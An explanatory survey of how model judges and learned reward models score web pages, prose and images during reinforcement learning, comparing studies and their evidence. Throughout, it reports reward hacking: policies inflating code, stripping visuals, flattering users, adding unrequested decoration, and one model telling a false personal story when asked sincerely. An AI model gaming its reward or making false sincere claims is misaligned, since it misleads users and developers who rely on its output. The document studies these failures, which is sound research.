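A static judge can read the code for an animation but can't watch it run. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 reading a page's code with an agent operating the page in a browser, using 502 checks of whether a page could do a particular thing. Both were 75.1% accurate overall. When GPT-4.1 concluded that a feature worked, it was right 72.1% of the time, and it found 90.0% of the working features. When the agent concluded that a feature worked, it was right 82.4% of the time, but it found only 70.3% of the working features because it sometimes failed to operate them.

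The Qwen team's second judge, the *interactive judge*, also operates the page. A planning model reads the task and information about the page, such as its buttons and the keys it responds to, and writes a complete list of actions. A browser carries out the clicks, scrolling and typing while recording the screen. A judge model then scores frames from the recording, together with the source code, against the checklist.

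Planning every action in advance takes less computation than letting an agent choose each one after seeing the result of the last, and it avoids mistakes that build on one another. Li and colleagues found that such mistakes kept their own multi-stage agent from outperforming ordinary model judges. But a fixed list of actions can't respond to what happens on the screen, which is a serious drawback for games, though a minor one for forms.

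The team then trained three policies with reinforcement learning, two rewarded by static judges and one by the interactive judge. The policies trained with static judges wrote more and more CSS and JavaScript, the code that controls a page's appearance and behaviour. The policy trained with the interactive judge kept its output length stable and scored higher on test tasks. Longer code can produce a richer page, so the growth alone doesn't prove reward hacking. The team reports no human ratings of the three policies.

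The team's explanation is that the interactive judge rewards what the page does when it runs, so extra code alone doesn't raise the score. This is plausible but incomplete, because the interactive judge also receives the source code. Perhaps the recording helps it detect when impressive code has no visible effect.

### Better function or better looks

The team also used the interactive judge to filter training data. An unfinished version of Qwen3.7-Plus wrote four pages for each request, and the team fine-tuned it on the pages the judge scored highest. Its score on an internal human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. On an automated benchmark, its rating rose by 36 points, enough to win about 55% of comparisons with the earlier version. Rerunning parts of that benchmark on the same model changed its rating by as much as 30 points, so the human result is the stronger evidence.

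The improvement was probably mostly in function, although the human score doesn't separate function from appearance. Function is the largest category in the static judge's checklists, and the interactive judge was designed to test it better. The team writes that current evaluators struggle to judge qualities such as natural animation, a comfortable visual hierarchy and "polish". The team doesn't report a control model fine-tuned on unfiltered pages, so some of the gain may have come from the extra training rather than the filtering.

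Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two qualities separately. They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly on requests for small browser games. An agent plays each generated game for up to eight turns, looking at the screen before choosing each action, and a judge scores the experience. The table shows automated scores for games and the model's accuracy on functional and visual checks of ordinary websites.

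| Training | Game function | Game looks | Website checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1 | 81.5 | 48.8 |
| Interactive judge | 60.5 | 71.3 | 52.2 |
| With a visual penalty, compared with the model's own earlier pages | 57.3 | 82.7 | 55.5 |
| With a visual penalty, compared with GPT-5.5's pages | 58.2 | 82.3 | 56.8 |
| With GPT-5.5 penalty and credit for code that ran | 63.2 | 87.5 | 56.9 |

With the interactive judge alone, function improved by 4.4 points while looks fell by 10.2. The policy had learned to simplify the visuals and leave out features, keeping a few interactions that were easy to verify, even though the judge also assessed the visual quality of screenshots. Scores on the website checks kept improving, so they did not reveal the problem.

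The remedy is to compare a screenshot of each game with one from a reference page. The reward becomes

reward = (interaction score − visual penalty) / 100

where both terms run from 0 to 100. The penalty is zero if the new page looks as good as the reference or better, so the policy gains nothing from surpassing it. The penalty restored the looks but gave up about half of the gain in function when GPT-5.5's pages were the reference, and nearly three quarters when the model's own earlier pages were. The model's own earlier pages worked as references at first, but several scores fell later in training. GPT-5.5's pages gave more stable results.

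Wang and colleagues then gave more credit to the parts of the code that had run during successful actions, and both scores rose. These scores all came from models, so they are weaker evidence about looks than human comparisons would be. But they show that a judge that uses the page can reward better function while the page becomes uglier. The Qwen team's filtering was less likely to make pages uglier, since it chose among pages the model could already write, and human evaluators would probably have noticed a large loss of visual quality.

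### Rewards for appearance

Xiao and colleagues made appearance the main part of the reward:

reward = 0.8 × screenshot score + 0.1 × interaction score + 0.1 × validity score

GPT-5 scores the screenshot, a browser agent tries up to three interactions, and a program checks that the HTML is valid. The screenshot score covers more than looks, with 40 of its 100 points for following the user's request, 30 for aesthetics and readability, and 30 for structure.

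They first fine-tuned two small models on examples that included web pages by GPT-5 and a large Qwen model, then applied this reward. The screenshot score of the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 73.3 to 78.1 after fine-tuning and to 81.9 after reinforcement learning. The number of successful interactions fell slightly after fine-tuning, from 0.67 to 0.62, then rose to 1.04 after reinforcement learning. The small weight on interaction was apparently enough to keep the policy from improving only the screenshots. But the same GPT-5 judge supplied both the screenshot reward and the final score, so the policy may have learned to match GPT-5's preferences.

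The human results are more informative. On 100 requests, people preferred the trained model's pages to those of each of two larger open models more than 55% of the time, and to those of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 about half the time. That is impressive for a small model, but people didn't compare its pages with those it made before reinforcement learning, so their preference may have come largely from its earlier training to imitate example pages.

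Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *WebGen-R1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to build websites with several pages. A site that fails to build earns nothing. Otherwise the reward is

reward = looks (0 to 5) + 0.1 if the site runs without errors + 0.1 if the reasoning is in the right format

A site that produces errors can therefore make up the loss by scoring a tenth of a point higher for looks. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together raised the model's looks score from 2.73 to 3.94, and the share of functional checks it passed from 1.6% to 29.2%. Much of the functional gain probably came from building more sites that ran, since the share that rendered rose from 31% to 96%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about the same for looks, 3.90, but passed 57.7% of the functional checks.

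Here too, the same model, GPT-4o, judged looks both during training and afterwards. Three front-end developers rated 101 of the generated sites, and their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with the reward. This is good evidence that the reward tracks developers' opinions, but the developers rated function and visual appeal together, so the correlation doesn't show how well the reward tracks looks alone.

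Later systems give more weight to what a screenshot can't show. *WebCoder* (2026) gives its screenshot judge a weight of 0.4 and combines it with programmatic checks of the page's structure. *WebUIProof* (2026) adds a small bonus for richer code to discourage pages that look acceptable but do nothing. That bonus could encourage the same growth in code that the Qwen team saw with its static judges.

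Designers can also supply the training signal directly. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (2025), a quality model first removes the worst generated screens so that designers don't waste time on obvious faults. The designers then give feedback on the plausible screens.

### Whether generated pages look alike

Scoring each page separately does not reward a policy for varying its designs. If a judge scores one style slightly higher, training can push every page toward it. Xiao and colleagues include "lighting, transparency, and gradients" in their description of good visual elements, so a plain page with excellent typography could lose points for being out of fashion.

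Researchers have found signs that AI tools produce repetitive designs, but not that the web as a whole has become more uniform. *Design Theater* (2026) measures how much design tools reuse similar colours and layouts, and concludes that they reduce variation while presenting their choices as tailored to the user. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) measures visual similarity among 73 sites that people made by describing them to an AI tool. It has no comparable set of other sites, so it can't attribute the similarity to the tool. Shin, Lee and Gao (2026), in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, also consider the effect on web design unclear. None of these studies isolates the effect of training on an aesthetic reward.

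Models can produce more variety than they do by default. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) generates ten pages from the same content and measures their diversity with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct designs in the set. The score ranges from 1 for ten identical pages to 10 for ten completely different ones. Giving the model a schema to guide each design raised visual and structural diversity for every model tested, compared with prompting alone. The score doesn't measure quality, so ten ugly pages could score well if their designs differed enough.

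## Prose scored by model judges

Automated tests can check very little about an essay or a story, so developers who train models to write well rely on model judges. This training can fail if the judge scores the worse text higher, the rubric leaves out something readers care about, or the policy learns one acceptable style and uses it for everything.

### Judges that prefer the model's version

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 then compared each replacement with the expert's original, in both orders. They preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote it and which model judged.

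A standard rubric made things worse, scoring the model's section higher every time. The instructions for writing these rubrics called for criteria that named the specific claims, methods and results the section should convey. A model can meet such criteria by packing the whole paper into each section, while a good human introduction leaves most of the detail for later. Rubrics for medical answers rewarded including more material in much the same way.

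The result shows a fault in the judges only if the experts' sections were better. The Meta team didn't ask people to compare them with the models' versions, and it chose the papers using writing ratings from Meta's own model, Muse Spark 1.1. Other evidence suggests that the fault is real. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first. A model judge gave the human reviews an Elo rating (a score computed from wins and losses, as in chess) of 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's reviews 2490, which predicts that GPT-5.2 would win almost every time. The same judge agreed moderately well with experts about which reviews covered the expected papers, but it couldn't recognise good synthesis.

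The LessWrong post *on slop 1* describes a smaller test in which the writer compared human paragraphs with model rewrites without knowing which was which. He preferred the human text in 90% of cases, while the model judge chose it in 5%. He points out that reversing the judge's verdicts wouldn't fix the problem, because picking the lowest-scoring of many versions isn't the opposite of picking the highest.

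### Fitting a rubric to expert writing

Li and colleagues at Meta use the expert originals to correct the rubric. One model reads a paper with a section missing and writes a rubric for that section, and a judge scores the expert's section and a model's section against it. The team then measures

gap = average score of expert sections − average score of model sections

A second model, Kimi K2.6, receives the rubric-writing instructions, the gap, and the judge's short comments on each pair, with the worst failures first. It rewrites the instructions to widen the gap. After seven rounds on 32 sections from eight papers, the team kept the version of the instructions that did best on 20 sections from five other papers. On those 20, the experts' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 out of 10, and the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7.

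The new instructions reward leaving things out. The largest weight, 35% to 40%, goes to whether a section includes only what serves its purpose, and one stray detail from elsewhere in the paper limits the score on that criterion to 5 out of 10.

The procedure rewards criteria that distinguish human writing from model writing, even if they don't measure quality. Kimi was told to avoid "superficial tells", but a criterion based on one would still be rewarded if it distinguished the two. Some of the resulting rules are too strict. One treats any mention of a paper's own method in its related-work section as a critical failure, although such sections often explain how the new work differs from earlier work. *Aligning Autoresearch* does so repeatedly in its related-work section on this method. Another rule bars methods from abstracts, where many readers expect to find them.

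Some evidence suggests that the rubrics also track quality. The best-written human papers outscored GPT-5.6's versions by 1.39 points, middling ones by 0.95 and the worst by 0.37. A rubric that detected only human authorship should have given all three groups a similar lead. This evidence is weaker because a model apparently also sorted the papers into these groups.

Even a well-fitted rubric needs a capable judge. For fiction, the expert text came from novels by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners. Using the same fitted rubric, GPT-5.6 scored the novelists' passages 4.5 points higher than Muse Spark's, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B scored them 0.8 points lower.

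### Training a writer against the fitted rubrics

The team trained Qwen3.5-27B to write paper sections, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. The team then fitted a second set of rubrics to the trained model's remaining faults, trained again with both sets, and fitted a third set only for testing. The table gives GPT-5.6's scores under each set, scaled so that the human originals score 10.

| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics (test only) |
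|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round of training | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude 5.5 Opus | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The first round raised the score on the rubrics used for training by 2.9 points but did not improve the score on the third set. The score on the second set fell, which is less surprising because the team had designed those rubrics to expose this policy's weaknesses. The second round is more encouraging because the policy improved by 1.2 points on rubrics it had never trained against.

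Li and colleagues rank writers by their lowest score across the three sets, which puts the trained model first with 9.6 and Claude 5.5 Opus second with 9.4. The two tie on the test-only rubrics. Eight of the ten models tested also score above the human experts on the second rubrics, which is the error that fitting was supposed to remove.

Jason Weston, one of the senior researchers, wrote "we've solved the AI slop problem" when he announced the work in September 2026. "AI slop" is a common name for fluent but poor AI writing. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that the human evidence consists of 38 judgments. In 18 of them, the researchers compared sections written for their own papers, without knowing which model wrote which, and preferred the trained model's version 16 times. In the other 20, they compared story continuations and preferred the trained model's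 version 19 times.

Those margins are too large to be due to chance, but both comparisons were with the untrained Qwen model. Nobody compared the trained model's writing with the expert originals or a leading model's writing. The raters also knew the kinds of fault they were trying to remove, so they may have recognised the untrained model's sections because these tended to summarise the whole paper. The evidence supports the claim that training improved a mid-sized model's writing, but not that the problem is solved. The technical report calls the human studies preliminary.

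The method also worked badly on Wikipedia articles. Training raised the score from 2.7 to only 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The team partly blames the judge used in training.

On stories, the score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, but the rubric failed to notice a large change in style. The novelists' sentences averaged 17 words and the untrained model's 13. After training, the model's averaged 27, and it wrote about half as many paragraphs as the novelists. A program can measure such features exactly, so the team tried a second reward:

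reward = rubric score × average match on 12 surface features

The features include sentence length, paragraphing and punctuation. Each earns full credit if it is within one standard deviation of the original passage, and progressively less beyond that. With this reward, sentences averaged 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2. The rubric gave both versions the same score, which suggests that it is barely sensitive to the rhythm of the prose. Counting features helps with this, but only for the features included in the reward.

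### Upvotes on short stories

Famous novels are examples of good prose, but they don't show which of two new stories people would prefer. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) took such preferences from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to prompts and upvote the ones they like.

Raw vote counts favor stories posted early, which have more time to collect votes. The researchers therefore paired two stories only if the one with more votes had appeared later. They also required at least 10 votes for each story and a lead of at least 25%. The longer story still won 65% of the time, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the rule about posting times levelled off at 65% accuracy, below the same model trained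 on the filtered pairs.

The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the story with more votes 73% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 78%. A model trained to name the winner directly also reached 78%, but a version trained to write out its reasoning first reached only 72%. The researchers conclude that explicit reasoning adds noise when judging stories. But the model learned its reasoning from GPT-4.1, which scored only 70% itself, and this may explain part of the drop.

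They also tested the reward model with human readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst of each set. Online workers preferred its best pick 57% of the time and its worst pick 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. Some of what the reward model learned carried over to AI-written stories, but the result is weak for a comparison between the top and bottom of 64. Nobody trained a policy against it, so its resistance to reward hacking is unknown. Upvotes also reflect one forum's tastes, which may differ from an editor's.

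### Trained writers and ordinary readers

A judge model can pick a different winner depending on whose preferences it learned. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had AI models and 28 graduates of leading American creative writing programmes write passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The graduates and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which. No graduate judged their own passages.

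The researchers first prompted GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions and examples. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage. The figures for prompted models are calculated from the paper's odds ratios.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: better writing | 27% | 58% |
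| General readers: better writing | 57% | 70% |
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

The two groups had opposite preferences about prose from prompted models. A reward model trained on the general readers' choices would have pushed a policy toward prose that trained writers reject. Those choices would also have given it little to learn from, because general readers hardly agreed with each other about quality. Their kappa was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The trained writers' verdicts are a better training signal because they are more consistent, but that doesn't make the trained writers right about what other people should enjoy.

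Fine-tuning brought the groups' preferences closer together. An AI detector flagged 97% of the AI passages before fine-tuning and 3% afterwards. Clichés explained part of the trained writers' dislike of detectable text before fine-tuning but not afterwards. Learning from good examples improved the output without optimising against a judge, as it did for the medical policy that imitated good answers from RubricHub. But the excerpts are short, and imitating an established author is easier than finding a voice of one's own. The prompted models also date from 2024, so newer ones might do better with trained readers.

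### Turning comparisons into a reward

An imperfect judge may do less damage if it compares two texts than if it scores each one separately. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparative judge built at Alibaba, mainly for Chinese writing. Like DeepSeek's reward model, it writes principles for each request and critiques the answers before scoring them, but it always compares exactly two answers and scores them from 0 to 10.

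The judge learned from about 10,000 pairs of texts for which the team already had a preference. Like DeepSeek's model, it earned 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. But if it scored the preferred text higher by less than two points, the reward shrank in proportion, so a lead of half a point earned only 0.25. This pushed the judge to distinguish clearly between similar texts.

To train the writer, the system generates a group of answers to one request and picks one at random as the reference. The judge compares every answer with it, and

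reward = +1 if the answer scores higher than the reference, −1 otherwise

The reference may be so poor or so good that nearly all the answers beat it or nearly all lose to it, so the system drops requests with results that are too lopsided. In a group of 16, it would keep a request with 12 wins and 4 losses but drop one with 13 wins and 3 losses. Over many random references, better answers win more often. The references come from the current policy, so the standard rises as the policy improves.

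The team compared this with an ordinary reward model that scores each answer separately. Both policies started from Qwen3-32B-Base.

| Measure | Separate scores | Pairwise judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy on creative writing pairs | 64.7% | 57.5% |
| Trained policy's score on the team's test set | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| Trained policy's score on WritingBench | 8.87 | 8.29 |
| Share of answer spent explaining or justifying itself | 22% | 4% |

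Training with the less accurate judge produced the better writer, as training with the less accurate checklist judge had for instruction following. The policy trained on separate scores began producing gibberish early in training, yet it scored higher on WritingBench, a public writing benchmark, so a good score there evidently doesn't guarantee a readable answer. The team's own test scores also come from a reward model, although Jia and colleagues found that its scores closely matched people's judgments.

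The human evaluation used a different starting model, which the team had already fine-tuned. On 166 requests, people preferred the version trained with the pairwise judge to the starting model 47 times, preferred the starting model 13 times, and called the rest ties. Against the same model trained with separate scores, the pairwise version won 28 times, lost 18 and tied 120, a lead small enough to be chance. The human judgments therefore confirmed that training with the pairwise judge improved the writing, but not that comparison beats separate scoring when the starting model is already competent. The two methods also used different training algorithms, so the judge may not account for all of the difference.

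### More than 10,000 rubrics

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes Rubicon, a system that tries to cover subjective tasks with more than 10,000 rubrics for qualities such as tone and creativity. Training a model to follow strict instructions can conflict with training it to be creative, so the team trained in stages, first on instructions and then on creative and empathetic writing.

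The team also looked at how the policy gamed its rewards, for example by flattering the user, and wrote "defense rubrics" that penalised those tricks. These rubrics resemble Kimi K2's rule against opening with a compliment and have the same limit, which is that a team can write a rubric against a trick only after noticing it.

Rubicon scored an average of 5.2 points higher than its starting model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, across eight benchmarks of open-ended tasks, and 2.4 points higher than the much larger DeepSeek-V3. It also gained 4.2 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics exam with only 30 problems. But the evidence of better writing comes from automated benchmarks, not readers. The largest gain, 13 points, was on Judgemark V2, which tests how well a model *grades* creative writing. Rubicon also gained 4.5 points on WritingBench, where the gibberish-producing policy also scored high.

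One of the examples shows that a style rubric can leave out truthfulness. Both models were asked when in their lives they had felt most alive. The starting model gave a stock reply that it has no feelings. Rubicon, trained with a rubric for plain narrative, told a vivid story about a mountain trek. The story is better prose and would suit a request for fiction, but it is false as a sincere answer, and criteria such as "calm acceptance" and "grounded realism" don't penalise that.

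### Stories that resemble one another

As with web pages, a judge that scores stories one at a time can make them all alike, even if it has good taste and a complete rubric. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that, of 20,000 stories written by four current models, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words, which include character names, places and professions. Any one story about Elias in a lighthouse might be good, but a reader who asked for ten stories would soon notice the repetition.

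The 11 words are rare in published fiction, and only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data for OLMo 3, an open model, contain any of them. Models' use of these words therefore can't be explained by copying what is common in their training data. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) reports that post-training narrows the themes, emotions and style of models' fiction, and cites research that traces recurring names and settings to preference data. The rarity of the 11 words is compatible with that research if preference training amplifies rare features.

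The formula for the ideal policy that Zhang and colleagues used shows how this could happen. Suppose that 4% of a model's stories contain one of these words, that such stories score 0.25 higher on average, and that the constant *k* is 0.05. Training would then multiply the odds of such a story by exp(0.25 / 0.05), or about 148, which would raise their share of the output from 4% to 86%. The numbers are invented, but they show that a modest, consistent preference in a judge can be enough to make most stories alike.

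Different wording can hide the repetition. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review, describes research in which stories shared few words but much of their plot. It also finds that separately trained models tend to produce similar answers, so switching models may not help much. Human judges can miss such patterns too. In the Hacker News thread *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, the user networked quotes the essayist Gwern, who thought that many of the contest's stories were veiled allegories about chatbots and their lack of power, and said that most judges had not noticed this while reading the semifinalists. That is one reader's interpretation, but a pattern like this becomes visible only across many stories.

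*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the human writing they are supposed to match, and that further fine-tuning on examples can correct either too little or too much variety. The narrowing caused by preference training is harder to fix. The paper links it to the preference data and to differences among annotators, and argues that it persists as the amount of data grows. Collecting more votes of the same kind therefore won't restore variety. A reward would have to compare each story with the others the policy writes, alongside a separate measure of quality.

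## Images scored by learned aesthetic models

For many images, the only test is whether people like looking at them, whereas a web page can also be checked for working buttons and a story for contradictions. Researchers have therefore trained scoring models on large collections of human reactions, without writing down any criteria. Such a model is an *implicit proxy* because its standards exist only in its fitted parameters, where nobody can read them.

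### From image features to a score

One of the most widely used scorers comes from LAION, a non-profit that compiles open datasets. As Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes it, the scorer starts from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, and the scorer computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

LAION fitted the weights w and the constant b to people's ratings of how much they liked an image, from 1 to 10. The data included 176,000 ratings of AI-generated images, along with ratings of 15,000 logos and 250,000 photographs from a photography contest site. Some more complex models predicted the ratings slightly better, but LAION kept the linear one because the team thought it ranked web images more attractively. LAION then selected 600 million web images that scored 5 or higher, and the developers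 of Stable Diffusion trained their first version on them.

LAION's scorer rates an image without using the prompt. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, trained a scorer that uses both. Trained annotators ranked several images for each of 8,878 prompts, and the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to the resulting pairs. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, collected choices from people who wanted the images for themselves. A user of their web app typed a prompt and chose between two images, and the app replaced the rejected one with a new image. Their scorer, PickScore, learned from the choices of 4,375 users.

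*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a language model that also takes images as input. The scorer predicts a mean and a spread for each image instead of a single number, so training can treat some human judgments as uncertain. *HPSv3++* (2026) updates it with newer images, all from one strong generator, and with separate human judgments of appearance and faithfulness to the prompt.

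The next table gives each scorer's accuracy in predicting people's choices on two older test sets. Guessing gets 50% on the first and 56.8% on the second, which gives partial credit for ties.

| Scorer | Human judgments collected | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | about 440,000 images in the rating datasets | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ImageReward | 136,892 pairs | 65.1% | 61.1% |
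| PickScore | 583,747 choices | 61.6% | 70.5% |
| HPSv3 | 1.17 million pairs | 66.8% | 72.2% |
| HPSv3++ | a further 212,000 pairs | 66.0% | 70.5% |

Accuracy on these tests has barely risen since 2023, probably because people disagree so much. Xu and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other on 65.3% of pairs, and the researchers themselves agreed on 71.2%. Human experts predicted users' choices 68.0% of the time, 2.5 points below PickScore, which Kirstain and colleagues therefore call "superhuman." But with 500 test examples that lead could easily be chance, and the experts were the team's friends and colleagues, who had to guess what a stranger had in mind.

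Scores are higher on newer test sets. HPSv3++ reaches 86.7% on the test set released with HPSv3, compared with 76.9% for HPSv3, and 79.1% on its own aesthetics test. Some of this may come from easier pairs. Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 people judge each pair, and average agreement was 76.5%, compared with 59.9% in the previous version of the dataset. For training, they kept only pairs where confidence in the raters' verdict exceeded 95%. *HPSv3++* dropped a pair if both HPSv3 and a second model disagreed with the human choice, which helped reduce its aesthetic pairs from 164,000 to 117,000. Removing choices that existing models fail to predict gets rid of some mistakes, but it also removes unusual tastes and makes the remaining choices easier to predict.

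### Training a generator on the score

The simplest use of a scorer is best-of-N selection. Kirstain and colleagues generated many images for each prompt, and people preferred the image PickScore scored highest to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time, and to the LAION predictor's highest-scoring image 85.1% of the time.

Training builds the preference into the generator. Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps. Xu and colleagues found that after about 30 of 40 steps, ImageReward's scores could already distinguish the images that would turn out well. Their training method stops at a random step between 30 and 40, predicts the finished picture and scores it. Since the scorer is a neural network, the system can calculate how a small change in each of the generator's parameters would alter the score, and it adjusts the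 parameters to raise the score. The researchers also kept training the generator on its original task to stop it from overfitting to the scorer. Other teams use group-relative reinforcement learning instead.

### Higher scores and worse pictures

*Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) adjusted a generator's starting noise to maximise the LAION score alone. As that score rose, the same images' scores from ImageReward and HPSv2 (the predecessor of HPSv3) steadily fell.

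Training on millions of human votes did not prevent the same problem. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Arena, trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena's public site, where people choose between images from unnamed models. They used it to train FLUX.2-dev, a strong open generator. They also tried checklists written for each prompt, with an average of 18 yes-or-no questions about whether the image contained the requested content. Two model judges then compared the results with the original generator's images.

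| Reward | Win rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score alone | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Faithfulness checklist alone | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Both | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Both, plus penalties for unrequested additions | 64.2% | 56.1% |

These are the best checkpoints from each run. When the generator was trained on the preference score alone, the reward kept rising while faithfulness to the prompt fell below the untrained generator's level and continued to fall. The images still looked good, but the generator added generic decoration and left out things the user had asked for. Training on the checklist alone produced the opposite fault, with washed-out detail and missing scenery.

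The mixed reward still had loopholes. One trained model put garbled lettering on a napkin when the prompt asked for no text, and produced something close to a photograph when asked for a storybook illustration. Ban and colleagues wrote a detector for each fault. If a detector finds its fault, the image loses any above-average preference reward. An image without the fault earns nothing extra, so this veto doesn't give the policy another score to maximize, as a bonus for passing the detectors would. With Gemini as judge, the win rate was 63.5% with the veto and 52.6% with a bonus instead.

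Public votes on Arena's site support the mixed approach. The final model, which averages the parameters of one run with the detectors and one without, scored 69 Elo points above the original FLUX.2-dev, equivalent to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The team didn't enter the model trained on preference alone, so the evidence of its decline comes from model judges.

With the mixed reward, training the preference model on more votes raised the win rate only slowly, from 60.7% for 100,000 votes to 64.2% for the full set.

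Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, offer an explanation for the lost faithfulness. In an ordinary preference pair, the two images differ in both looks and accuracy, so a scorer can often predict the winner from looks alone. They tested scorers on Winoground, which checks whether a model can match an image to the right one of two captions that arrange the same things differently. HPSv3 got 66.9%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with no preference training, got 83.4%. Su and colleagues say HPSv3 was built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but Ma and colleagues say it was built from the earlier Qwen2-VL, so preference training may not explain the whole gap. In a cleaner test, Su and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on ImageReward's preference data, and it also lost much of its ability to read images.

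To address this, they add pairs in which the image stays the same and the prompt changes, so the scorer can't use looks to choose between the two. Generators trained with the resulting scorer beat those trained with other scorers by an average of 5.5% on GenEval, an automated test of whether images contain the right objects in the right numbers and places.

Scorers also miss obvious defects. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pairs clean images with images that have visible structural flaws, such as implausible objects. None of the tested reward models consistently scored the clean image higher, and several often gave both the same score.

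Training can also make a generator repetitive. HPSv3++ reports that images for the same prompt grew more alike during training, and the spread of HPSv3's scores for them shrank from 1.07 to 0.82. The HPSv3++ scorer takes the stage of training as an input and spreads its scores further apart at later stages. The wider spread is weak evidence of a better scorer, because the scorer was trained to produce it. When the generator's training divides scores by the group's standard deviation, a wider spread has no effect unless the order of the images also improves. The human evidence is more persuasive. Twelve people compared images for 100 prompts and preferred the generator trained with HPSv3++ to one trained with HPSv3 77.5% of the time. The comparison left out the untrained generator, so it doesn't show whether either scorer improved the images.

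### Whose taste the ratings record

A preference for pictures of Paris would be easy to spot and correct in a rubric, but finding one in a learned scorer requires running the scorer on a great many pictures. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) did this with the LAION predictor in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, using 6.5 as the threshold for a high score because other researchers often use it.

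| Images | Scored 6.5 or higher |
|---|---|
| Édouard Cortès (Paris street scenes) | 208 of 214 |
| Antoine Blanchard (Paris street scenes) | 168 of 170 |
| Pablo Picasso | 1 of 762 |
| Salvador Dalí | 0 of 479 |
| Andy Warhol | 0 of 107 |

In the collection of New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art, none of the 13,054 images from the Islamic art department reached 6.5, and neither did any of the 6,191 from the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Those departments hold many physical objects, and the predictor may simply give low scores to catalogue photographs of things like bowls, but that can't explain Picasso's scores. Scores also varied by subject. Among 1.2 billion captioned web images, those whose captions mention women were more likely than average to pass the threshold, while those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ people were less likely.

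Taylor and colleagues traced the ratings mainly to English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. These raters were asked what they liked, not to set a standard for web images in general. Researchers still use the predictor. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) includes it in a training reward, though images that match the prompt too poorly get no reward. *Cosmos 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of generative models, uses a similar scorer to measure image quality.

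A bias can also come from something most raters share. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, which should be about equal in technical quality, people tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher. They did so even when asked to judge image quality, though the effect was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference. People rated attractiveness after ranking the images, so liking a picture may have raised their opinion of the face.

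The researchers then edited 40 facial features one at a time and scored the results. For PickScore, HPSv3 and two other preference models, attractiveness was the feature most strongly correlated with the score (0.49 to 0.68). ImageReward was the exception, at 0.30, possibly because its instructions to annotators stressed accuracy and fidelity over personal taste.

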